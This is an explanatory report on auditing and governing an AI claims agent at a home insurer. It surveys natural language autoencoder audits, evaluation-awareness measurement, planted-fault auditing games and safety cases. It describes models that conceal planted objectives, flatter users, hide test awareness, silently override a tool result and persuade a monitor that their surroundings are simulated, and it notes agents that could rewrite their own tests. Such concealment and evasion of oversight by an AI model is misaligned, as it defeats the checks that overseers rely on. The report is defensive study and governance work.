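Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, descriptions of the model's internal workings referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from replying in Russian. It seemed to persistently treat Russian as the user's real first language. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and later found matching training data.

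The NLA correctly pointed to the malformed data, but people might have looked there anyway. Karvonen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the NLA paper, described the fault to two older Claude models without giving the cause. Opus 4.1 named the malformed data as its first guess in nine of ten attempts. Opus 4.5 did so in three, and included it among its first three guesses in six. A good guess would still have needed checking, in this case against the training data.

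The insurer might see a similar fault if its agent looked up the wind speed on the date of a claim and then ignored the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and relied on its own figure. A separate method that traces how features influence the output supported this account.

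Later audits have used NLAs in the same way. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as common in pre-release checks. For example, researchers training Claude Opus 4.8 found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer had mentioned.

### Measuring unstated evaluation awareness

A model can recognize that it is being tested without saying so in its output. To look for this in Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated a description of the model's internal activity at each token, and had an AI grader check whether the description referred to a test. If at least one did, they counted the model as aware of the test in that transcript. Two researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the AI grader on 97% of them.

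The measured rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model never stated any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rate of 26% for a popular set of programming problems and 16% for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was under 1% for ordinary conversations with users.

No one can look up what the model really registered, so the researchers checked whether the measurement moved when it should:

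- It was generally higher on tests than in real use. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work, it flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- Pushing the model's activations toward or away from awareness of a test moved the measurement in the expected direction on all six evaluations they tried.
- Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measurement or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried, although some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

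These results are good evidence that the measurement tracks something real, but the percentage can't be taken literally. Each transcript has 50 descriptions that could be flagged, so if the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would be counted as aware by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one in 100, about 39% would be. Checking more tokens per transcript would also raise the percentage, even if the model stayed the same.

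The measurement can also be too low. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The researchers had sampled 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and even the tokens next to a written suspicion often produced descriptions that didn't mention it. They recommend using the measurement only to compare tests or conditions. For example, the insurer's vendor could check whether the agent shows more awareness on a batch of old claims than on live ones. If it clearly does, that would be a reason to discount the scores on the old claims.

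### Accurate reconstructions from false descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain false details. One attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt that didn't contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions against the original texts and found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims repeated at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. False claims remained about as common throughout training, while the writing got worse. Readers can check claims about the input against the original text, but they have no such text for claims about the model's reasoning.

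*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the training objective causes this problem. The reconstructor needs enough information to identify the activation, and a wrong description can supply it. If the verbalizer always wrote "flood" for a burst pipe, the reconstructor could learn that "flood" meant a burst pipe, and the score wouldn't drop. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts an early experiment by Chalnev that found something similar. Descriptions from a similar tool picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

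Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is reassuring about codes that depend on exact wording, but less so about consistent falsehoods, because a false claim about a flood keeps its meaning in French. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that in an artificial setting where the truth was known, pairs of modules consistently developed false wording that the reconstruction relied on. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different training signal that limits the growth of false claims, so part of the problem may be fixable.

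### Auditing games

Researchers need to know how often a tool finds real problems, but nobody knows what problems an ordinary model has. In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran an early game in 2025, in which three of four human teams discovered the planted objective.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused that setup with an AI agent as the investigator. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One such bias favored recipes with chocolate. The target then learned to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. To win, the investigator had to find the common cause of the target's odd behaviors.

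Investigators with an NLA but no access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Without the NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, with or without the training data. They revealed individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the motive that connected them. Investigators who could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did well without any interpretability tool, and the NLA did not improve their results.

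So the NLA made a real difference when the investigator had little else to go on, but it still failed at least 85% of the time. That test also covered only one model with one planted objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring Russia's interests. The models had also learned not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

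| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second AI writing many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI prompting the model to write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| A second AI choosing the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A tool that pushes the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't look inside the model. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in particular cases. On one model biased against AI regulation, they raised the investigator's successes from one run in 16 to eight, but two of the prompting tools each raised them to 15. The tool for making models honest did harm because the models reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on those.

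Results depended heavily on how researchers had planted the behavior. On models that had learned it from documents, tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When those models also had stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points. A vendor that reports good results on one set of planted faults may have chosen an easy set.

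### The Pando benchmark

An investigator using an interpretability tool may succeed for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as the model explaining itself when asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by training 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. For example, a model might be given ten facts about a car and decide whether to buy it, with only one to four of those facts affecting the decision. Some models had learned to explain their rule honestly, some to give a false rule, and some to give no explanation. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict further decisions.

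| What the investigator saw besides the ten decisions | No explanation trained | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model worked best when the model was honest, but made results worse when it lied. Relevance patching, the best of the gradient-based methods, added about four to six points in every column. A gradient measures how much the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" would change if one part of the input changed slightly, so it is sensitive to which facts affect the decision. The other tools mostly detected which facts were present. Circuit tracing, which tries to follow the influence of features through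 the model, did no better than the ten decisions alone.

Zhong and colleagues then had an AI agent look for a better method than relevance patching. The agent tried 78 variations over about 25 hours, for roughly $600, and improved on relevance patching by one or two points, mostly within the margin of error.

### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

These experiments help a deployer only if real faults behave like planted ones. Karvonen and colleagues tested the tools on behavior that arose naturally. The task was again to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's response. They gave the predictor an NLA, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three helped. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma 3 27B, no setting they tried changed the AUC by more than about 0.01.

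They suggest that a planted fault stands out because it adds something foreign to the conversation. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, an investigator can look for an active concept that nobody has mentioned. A natural fault usually depends on something already in the prompt. The tools' outputs typically included both the cause and the behavior but almost never connected them. For prompt changes that altered the behavior, NLA descriptions contained the causal link only 0.6% of the time. An insurer reading that its agent represented "poor English" and "refusal" would still not know whether one had led to the other.

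Planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that distort the results. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the Pando models and found that they had become worse at conversation and that their written reasoning had become easy to tell from the original model's. They retrained the models with a gentler method. A simple tool that converts activations into likely next words then improved most on the models that had recovered the most general ability. Pando may therefore understate what some tools can do, while games with conspicuous faults overstate it. The insurer's worst problems would probably be natural ones, such as a tendency to distrust handwritten quotes, so the results of Karvonen and colleagues seem the most relevant to it.

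### Hopes and doubts about interpretability

Amodei wrote in 2025 that interpretability was "on the verge" of a breakthrough. He bet strongly that within five to ten years it would provide an "MRI for AI", a scan that reliably finds most of a model's problems. Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where interpretability could reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also described a race in which AI might become extremely powerful before the scan was ready, and he considered it basically unacceptable to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

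The NLA is the kind of advance Amodei hoped for, since an untrained reader can understand its output. But it finds a planted objective 15% of the time, which is far from a reliable scan. These results make the 2027 goal look ambitious, though AI is speeding up research and could speed up this work too.

Lan and colleagues worry more about whether anyone can check discoveries than about how quickly they are made. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performed the same task. A third study showed that each was partly right. Experts needed these three attempts even though the networks were small and the task was a well-defined mathematical one. An insurer's risk officer has no accepted standard for judging a vendor's claim about a much larger model.

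Barez and colleagues think looking inside models will remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioral tests miss. But they warn that partial understanding can create false confidence, and they would treat interpretability as one safeguard among several. They would also generally let developers deploy systems that meet well-defined practical standards before anyone fully understands them, except in special cases such as high-stakes uses. This position fits the evidence better than waiting for complete understanding or ignoring the tools. It also requires the other safeguards to be good enough without interpretability.

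### What a deployer can use

The insurer has no access to its hosted agent's activations, so it can't train a probe or run an NLA. It could ask the vendor to do either, or have an outside auditor with sufficient access look into a specific question.

An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, would give the insurer full access. Anthropic has released its NLA code and trained NLAs for several open models. A medium-sized company could also train its own NLA. The main training stage for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, or 576 processor-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at $3 per processor-hour. Finding someone who can tell real results from spurious ones would be much harder and more expensive.

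Using an NLA on everything is impractical because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation it reads. A full reading of a 6,000-token claim would take three million tokens of output. Sampling 50 tokens from each of 100 contested refusals would take 2.5 million. A probe could run on all 20,000 claims, but only for questions the insurer had prepared.

Switching models to gain transparency could also make customers worse off. If the open model made 30 serious errors a month and the hosted one 20, the tools would have to help staff catch at least ten more errors a month to make up the difference. Nothing in the experiments suggests that they would. For most questions about a particular refusal, the insurer can change the file and run the agent again, which works on a hosted model and tests the cause directly. Reading activations is more useful for questions that can't be answered this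 way, such as whether the agent suspected it was being tested.

If the vendor says it looked inside the model and found no hidden objective, the insurer should ask how much of the model it examined. Barez and colleagues recommend that a report state which parts of the model the search covered and which tools it used, instead of announcing that no deceptive mechanism exists. The insurer could also ask how often the same audit finds deliberately planted faults.

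### Failed searches and more capable models

Suppose a risk officer thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent has a hidden objective. An audit would find such an objective 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance becomes

(0.10 × 0.85) ÷ (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 8.6%

The officer has learned very little. Ten clean audits would lower the chance to about 2% if each had an independent 15% chance of success, but repeated audits with the same tool can fail for the same reason. In the Haiku 3.5 game, an NLA that read activations from just before the middle of the model detected the hidden motive. NLAs that read them two thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned individual biases. A verbalizer may also be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a planted behavior.

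The tools need to be refitted as models change. A probe or autoencoder fitted to one model's activations may give wrong readings for the next without warning the user. Some of the work does carry over to modified versions of the same model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied an NLA to the differences between models trained to conceal a secret word and their originals, and recovered the word for most of them. But a vendor that moves to a new model every four months would have to rebuild and retest its tools three times a year. The more detailed methods also require more computation for larger models. Barez and colleagues note that one kind of circuit analysis already takes thousands of processor-hours to set up for a model with nine billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

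A capable model might also learn, even without intending to, to represent things in ways the tools can't read. Suppose the vendor uses a probe to find that the agent represents customers' ethnicity, then trains the agent until the probe no longer detects it. The training may have removed the information, or it may have only changed how the agent represents it, so that the probe misses it.

AI models already do much of the auditing. In both the Haiku 3.5 game and AuditBench, an AI agent ran the investigation and another AI model judged the result. This allows far more searches than people could conduct, but the agents often used their tools badly. In AuditBench, agents that could have the audited model continue raw text did not use that option in two thirds of their runs. In other runs, a sparse autoencoder showed features about programming contests, which were closely related to the model's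 planted habit of faking solutions to coding tests, but the agents still asked generic questions. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use the tools better.

A better auditor may still share the weaknesses of the model it examines, especially if both come from the same developer. Anthropic's own monitor accepted Mythos 5's argument that its surroundings were simulated, and an AI auditor reading an NLA's description of that argument could accept it too. The vendor could test for this by planting faults in copies of the agent, such as a tendency to refuse more claims from one postal district. Auditors built on different developers' models would then search for the faults. If they all missed the same ones, adding another AI auditor would probably not help much.

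## Running the system: decisions, owners, changes and incidents

The insurer will have gaps in its knowledge of the agent however much it tests and audits it, but someone still has to decide whether to let the agent settle claims. The evidence for that decision is spread across test spreadsheets, vendor reports and handlers' memories, and some of it describes an earlier version of the agent. Whoever decides needs to know which evidence is still valid and who will act if that changes.

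### Six conditions for accountable partial understanding

Dykstra set out six conditions in October 2026 that partial understanding has to meet before it counts as accountable. Meeting them doesn't make a system safe. Applied to the insurer, they look like this:

| Condition | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Bounded scope and explicit assumptions | The error rate from rechecked payments applies to one model version and to claims under $5,000 |
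| Inspectable evidence | An auditor can open the rechecked files without relying on the agent's summary of them |
| Assigned responsibility | A named manager answers for the error rate |
| Visible residual unknowns | The insurer records that nobody has tested the agent after a major storm |
| Actionability | The supervisor on duty can see what the agent is doing and stop a payment |
| Temporal maintenance | A new model version cancels the error rate until someone retests |

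The organization records the unknowns in a register. Many companies already keep a list of accepted risks, but Dykstra wants each unknown tied to a specific claim about the system, with an owner and a consequence. For the storm entry, software might stop the agent whenever more than 1,500 insurance claims arrive in a day, over twice the usual number. Entries can also expire, since an organization may tolerate an unknown during an emergency but not for years. If nobody knows whether the agent treats customers worse when they write poor English, the insurer could allow 60 days to find out and, if the question is still open, send those customers' claims to handlers. The register will still omit unknowns that nobody has thought of.

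Dykstra suggests two ways to check whether these arrangements work. One is evidence linkage, which measures whether someone can trace each statement about an action to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. An auditor could pick 50 settled insurance claims and look for the documents, model version, limits in force and owner for each. If the trail is complete for 46 of them, the linkage is 92%, and the auditor can see which records need fixing for the other four.

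Invalidation latency is the time an organization takes to recognize that its understanding of a system is out of date. For example, the vendor might replace the model and send the notice to a procurement inbox. If the notice takes three weeks to reach the people who test the agent, the agent settles about 14,000 claims while the insurer relies on the old model's record. If a nightly test detects the change and someone reads the result the next morning, the agent settles only about 670 claims in that time. Auditors can measure the latency by deliberately changing something, such as a test copy's instructions, and timing how long the owner takes to react.

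Dykstra calls the proposal "a framework, not a completed method" and reports no trials of it. Its components, such as independent review and change control, have long been used in software security. Nobody has shown that organizations combining them this way have fewer failures with AI agents or can keep the records current at a reasonable cost.

### A safety case for the claims agent

A safety case arranges the same information into an argument. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide it into claims, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. They point out that aircraft and railway engineers can usually leave a safety case alone until the next design change, whereas the owner of an AI application may not control when its model changes. Each part of the insurer's safety case therefore needs to specify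 an event that would make it invalid.

The top claim might be: "Until June 30, the agent can settle 20,000 claims a month of up to $5,000 each, with no more than 20 serious errors a month taking effect." The insurer would define a serious error as a decision wrong by more than $500. The chief risk officer owns the top claim, and other people own the subclaims.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Main assumption | Owner | What voids it |
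|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 seriously wrong payments a month at most | No serious error in 7,500 rechecked payments | Future claims resemble the checked ones | Head of claims quality | A new model, new instructions or a major storm |
| About 12 wrongful refusals a month at most get past the handlers | Handlers caught 57 of 60 planted wrongful refusals | Real ones are as easy to catch as planted ones | Head of claims | Handlers average under eight minutes per review |
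| The agent can't pay over $5,000 or decide a claim for an uninhabitable home | Staff tried both with the agent's credentials and failed | Claim files show correctly whether a home is habitable | Head of IT | Any change to permissions or payment software |
| Staff can stop the agent within a minute and take over urgent claims | They did so in the last drill | Enough trained handlers are available | Operations manager | A failed drill, or fewer than 30 trained handlers |

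The first two figures come from the earlier arithmetic. The agent makes about 18,000 payments a month, and 7,500 clean checks put the upper bound on its error rate at one in 2,500, so it could make up to 7.2 payment errors a month. Handlers missed three of 60 planted errors, so their true miss rate could be as high as 12.4%. If the agent turns down 100 valid claims a month, up to 12.4 wrongful refusals could get through. The total is 19.6 errors a month.

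That leaves almost no margin. If the agent refuses 110 valid claims a month, the total rises to 20.8 and the argument's top claim fails. Each bound also has 95% confidence, so the insurer is guaranteed only about 90% confidence that both hold. An executive who saw "95%" next to each figure might miss this, and writing out the argument makes it easier to notice.

The third and fourth subclaims don't add to the total. The limits prevent the agent from making the most harmful errors, and the ability to stop it caps how long the insurer is exposed if one of the first two subclaims turns out to be false. The case doesn't claim that the agent lacks hidden objectives, because neither the insurer's tests nor its vendor's can support that claim. Whether it has any belongs in the register of unknowns, under the chief risk officer's name.

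### Evidence counted twice

Several pieces of evidence can all depend on one assumption. Suppose the insurer's claims manual wrongly lists leaks hidden behind walls as excluded from its policies. The vendor copied the manual into the agent's instructions, the handlers trained on it, and the quality team uses it to recheck decisions. The agent refuses a valid claim, a handler approves the refusal, and the quality team records no error. The three judgments agree because they all repeat the manual's mistake.

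Suppose a risk officer initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be good or bad. Three checks always pass a good agent, and each passes a bad one 10% of the time. If the checks are independent, a bad agent passes all three once in 1,000 times, so three passes should make the officer about 99.9% confident that the agent is good.

If a shared mistake accounts for half of each check's failures to catch a bad agent, all three checks will pass the same bad agent at least 5% of the time. The officer should then be only about 95% confident, instead of 99.9%. Adding 100 more checks with the same flaw would hardly raise that confidence.

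For conventional models, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) advises banks to assess the combined risk of models that rely on common assumptions, data or methods. For AI agents, Dykstra warns that two models with the same prompts, tools, data and organizational incentives provide redundancy without real independence.

The insurer could list the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and look for repeats. It could then pay a lawyer who has never seen the manual to decide 100 refused claims from the policy wording alone. The lawyer's review would probably teach the insurer more about hidden leaks than another 1,000 rechecks by the quality team.

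### Retesting after a change

The agent's model, instructions and tools can all change, and different people often make those changes. The vendor replaces the model (sometimes without notice), the claims department edits the instructions, and the IT department connects a new database. In *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026), IT leaders listed model changes and agent permissions among their challenges for 2027. The insurer can require every change it controls to go through one person, who checks which parts of the safety case the change invalidates.

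Repeating the whole test would mean rechecking 7,500 payments at ten minutes each, or 1,250 hours of work, so managers would be tempted to call most changes minor. But the insurer already knows the correct decisions for those claims, so it can run the new version on the same files, with payments disabled, and review only the decisions that changed. If 3% changed, staff would have 225 files to review, which would take under 40 hours. If none contains a serious error, the new version also has a clean record on 7,500 claims.

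This shortcut has weaknesses. The model may recognize old files as a test, the vendor may have tuned it on them, and last year's claims may not resemble next month's. The insurer should regularly replace part of the set and check live claims more heavily for a period after the test. It should also avoid changing the model and the instructions in the same week, because if the results get worse, it won't know which change to reverse.

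A new tool needs a different test. If the insurer lets the agent email repair firms, staff can't use old claim files to find out what it will write or how it will react to a dishonest reply. They would have to try the tool in a closed environment, repeat the checks of the agent's limits, and require approval for every email at first. The same promotion rules would apply as for any other new authority.

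Sometimes there is no time to retest first. The Federal Reserve's guidance accepts that a bank may have an urgent business need to use a conventional model before validating it, and suggests telling the people affected about the model's limitations and restricting or monitoring its use more closely. If the vendor withdrew the old model on two days' notice, the insurer could similarly lower the payment cap from $5,000 to $500 until it had test results for the new one.

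### Monitoring live claims

The cheapest way to monitor the agent is to count things the insurer already records, such as refused claims. The agent normally refuses about 67 claims a day, and chance alone rarely pushes the number above 90. If a fault raised the refusal rate from 10% to 15%, the agent would refuse about 100 a day, and an alarm set at 90 would probably go off on the first day. The count can't show whether the refusals are wrong, and it would miss a fault that made the agent refuse some valid claims and pay an equal number of invalid ones.

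People have to read files to catch such faults. Checking 300 random decisions a week takes 50 hours. If serious errors rose to 1% of claims, a week's sample would have a 95% chance of containing at least one, but if they rose only to 0.1%, the chance would be 26%. The insurer can improve on random sampling by also checking more claims where it expects trouble, such as those under new policy types, but it has to keep the two samples separate, because mixing them would make the overall error rate look higher than it is.

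### Logs the agent cannot edit

When a decision turns out to be wrong, investigators need to know what the agent received and did. The log should contain the documents as they arrived, the model version, the instructions, each tool call, the decision, and who approved it. Dykstra points out that a log is evidence of the events it records but doesn't establish why they happened.

The agent must not be able to change this record. Dykstra recommends that an agent proposing a change not control the logging settings, approval policy, tests or register of unknowns. This matters more as agents take on technical work, because a coding agent may rewrite the tests along with the code, and a security agent may alter the logging. The insurer's agent could weaken its own tests if staff asked it to write the test claims.

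The insurer can use software that the agent has no permission to control to send the log to storage that accepts new entries but no edits. Each entry can include a code computed from the previous entry, so if someone alters an old entry, it will no longer match the code in the next one. Notes that the agent writes in customer files don't count as a log, because the agent can revise them and may leave out what matters.

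### A fallback that people can run

Stopping the agent protects customers only if someone else can do its work. If a handler needs half an hour to settle a claim from scratch, 20,000 claims a month would take about 60 handlers. Suppose the insurer has kept 30 for reviews and larger claims. Even if they stopped their other work, they could do only half of the agent's work, and a two-week outage would leave nearly 5,000 claims waiting.

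The insurer should decide in advance which customers come first. Handlers might take claims for damaged heating or wiring on the day they arrive and leave broken fences for later. Retired handlers or a claims-handling firm could provide extra help, but only under a contract signed before the outage. A second AI vendor may not help if its product runs on the same developer's model, since a fault in that model could stop both products.

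Settling a few hundred claims a month from scratch keeps handlers in practice, but it doesn't prepare a department to take over the whole workload. To prepare for that, the insurer could turn off the agent for one unannounced day each quarter, count the claims handled and recheck a sample for errors. If handlers took 45 minutes per claim instead of 30, the remaining staff could do only a third of the agent's work, and the fourth subclaim of the safety case would need revising. Each drill would delay a few hundred routine claims by a day or two, which seems acceptable in exchange for finding this out before a real outage.

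### Incidents without a known cause

Suppose a customer's lawyer shows in May that the agent refused a valid burst-pipe claim and that a handler approved the refusal. The insurer reruns the file 30 times, and the agent approves the claim every time. The vendor finds nothing unusual, but a search turns up 11 similar refusals since February. The insurer can't explain the incident, and customers may still be receiving wrongful refusals.

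To contain the incident, the supervisor on duty stops the agent from refusing burst-pipe claims, without waiting for a meeting. Staff copy the logs, instructions and model settings before anyone changes them, because repairs can destroy the only evidence of what went wrong.

Until the insurer finds the cause, it can't know which other claims the fault affects, so it should restrict the agent's authority beyond the known cases. It could stop the agent from refusing any water-damage claims. If that affects 500 claims a month, settling them by hand would take 250 hours, which is less than two full-time employees work in a month.

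The insurer should compensate customers whose claims were wrongly refused. The agent has refused 600 burst-pipe claims since February, and rechecking all of them takes about 100 hours. People other than the handlers who approved the refusals should do this, starting from the customers' documents. If they find 30 wrongful refusals and the average claim is $1,500, the insurer owes $45,000, plus interest and any costs the delay caused. It can pay before knowing what went wrong inside the model, because the customers were entitled to the money either way.

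Those 30 errors are 5% of the agent's burst-pipe refusals. If the vendor changes the instructions to fix them, the agent needs to be retested. By the rule of three, 60 refusals without an error would show, with 95% confidence, only that the new error rate is below the old 5%. Showing that it is below 0.5% would take 600, or three months' worth. During that time, the agent can record its decisions without acting on them while handlers settle the claims.

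An explanation would make this much quicker. Lee and colleagues describe a root-cause argument, in which engineers explain a failure, remove its cause and confirm that the failure stops. In their example, a system kept crashing after long use, and engineers considered three possible causes before tracing the crashes to memory leaks. Lee and colleagues also warn that such reasoning depends on expert judgment and is prone to confirmation bias. The insurer's managers want the agent back in service, so they may be too ready to accept the first plausible explanation.

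If no explanation survives testing, the incident report should list the cause as unknown. The case for restoring the agent's authority then depends on showing that handlers would catch the errors whatever causes them. In this incident, they let through 30 errors on burst-pipe claims alone, about ten a month, while the safety case allowed about 12 a month across all claims. The second subclaim is therefore doubtful until the insurer improves the reviews and tests them again. If it can't do so within a set period, perhaps six months, it should make the restriction permanent.

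### What supervisors and the law require

For 15 years, American banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7 when they tested and managed their models. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, quoted earlier on shared assumptions. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to work out suitable controls under their own risk management. It is not enforceable, though supervisors can still act against illegal or unsafe practices.

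Even so, bank examiners kept asking about AI. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, describes questions about which data a system can reach, whether the bank has a "kill switch", who has authority to intervene, and how the bank would leave a vendor after a safety breach. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

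On November 4, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for examiners that covers some of what SR 26-2 leaves out. The framework is titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), after the US administration's new name for AI. The OCC suggests classifying systems by the consequences of failure, how much authority they have and how much human oversight they get, since a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

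Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new requirements, but it indicates what examiners may look for, including named owners, reassessment after material changes, and tested ways to suspend a system and recover from its failures. It also says monitoring may need to cover rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance.

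None of this binds the home insurer, because American states regulate insurance. In December 2023, their regulators agreed in a model bulletin that insurers should have a written program for managing AI, including systems they buy. About half the states have since adopted the bulletin.

The European Union makes some of these practices legal duties. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Deployers who have reason to think the system presents a serious risk must suspend it and notify the provider and the authorities. These duties have been postponed to December 2, 2027, along with the other high-risk rules. High-risk uses include pricing life and health insurance, so a European insurer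 might have to meet the duties for its pricing system but not for its home-claims agent.

Surveys suggest that many companies are not ready for such questions, but these surveys often come from companies that sell help with the problem. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, cites a 2026 report by Deloitte, which sells advice on managing AI. In that report, nearly three quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, and 21% had a mature way of governing them. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the agents had affected the firms' business or customers. The article is tagged with the name of Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI. "Gone rogue" could cover anything from a wrong email to a stolen database, so the figure is weak evidence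 of how much harm the agents did.

### When not to deploy

Some uses should fail this process, such as those that could cause harm that nobody can reverse and no separate control can prevent. Suppose the insurer wants its agent to order contractors to strip damaged houses, and decides it can tolerate stripping the wrong house once in ten years. At 20,000 orders a month, that is one error in 2.4 million orders. To show from the agent's record that it meets this limit, the insurer would need 7.2 million orders without an error, which would take 30 years. The insurer would have to require a person to confirm each address, or keep the agent out of this work.

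The lack of a fallback is another. If the insurer has dismissed its handlers and the agent starts refusing valid claims, managers must either leave it running or shut it off and leave every customer without an answer. They will probably leave it running and convince themselves that the fault is small. An insurer in this position should hire handlers again before it gives the agent more work.

A system also should not run when nobody can stop it in time. The halt may not work, the only person with the authority to use it may be asleep, or the system may act faster than anyone can respond. The insurer could fix the second problem by allowing payments only while a supervisor is on duty. Dykstra calls a person who is formally in charge but lacks the evidence, time or authority to intervene a "liability sink". Naming such a person in the safety case would make the insurer look accountable without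 making its customers safer.

Refusing to deploy also has drawbacks. Human handlers make mistakes they can't undo, and customers may wait weeks for a decision that an agent could make in minutes. Leaving out an agent that could approve emergency hotel stays at 3 a.m., when no handler is working, could also harm families. The insurer could let the agent approve a few nights and leave refusals to people in the morning. Most of the agent's errors would then cost the insurer some hotel bills, and a family the agent failed to help would be no worse off than if there were no agent.

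### Will the records become paperwork?

Engineers have good reason to be suspicious of safety cases. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed serious dangers and become a paperwork exercise, largely because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

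The American Banker piece makes a similar complaint about AI. It notes that Enron had a risk committee, and argues that a policy against unapproved tools is only an instruction until a company can show that staff follow it and what happens when they don't. Dykstra acknowledges that competition and fear of liability also encourage companies to leave unknowns out of their records, and that security culture has often rewarded people for sounding certain. If the insurer recorded that it had never tested the agent after a storm, a customer's lawyer could use that entry against it.

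The insurer can reduce this danger by connecting the records to the agent's permissions. If a subclaim's owner doesn't renew it by its expiry date, the payment software could lower the cap to $500. Managers would notice within the hour, and someone would have to examine the evidence or accept the slower service. Owners might still renew without reading the evidence, so auditors should occasionally give them a subclaim with outdated evidence and see whether they object.

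The records should also be short enough for a chief risk officer to read before signing. Four subclaims and a dozen unknowns fit on two pages. At the end of each year, the insurer could count how often an entry led someone to stop the agent, narrow its limits or run a new test. With three model changes a year and a few storms, there should be at least one such case. If there are none, the insurer should assume that nobody has been using the records, and keep the agent at its current limits until someone has checked the records against what the agent does.
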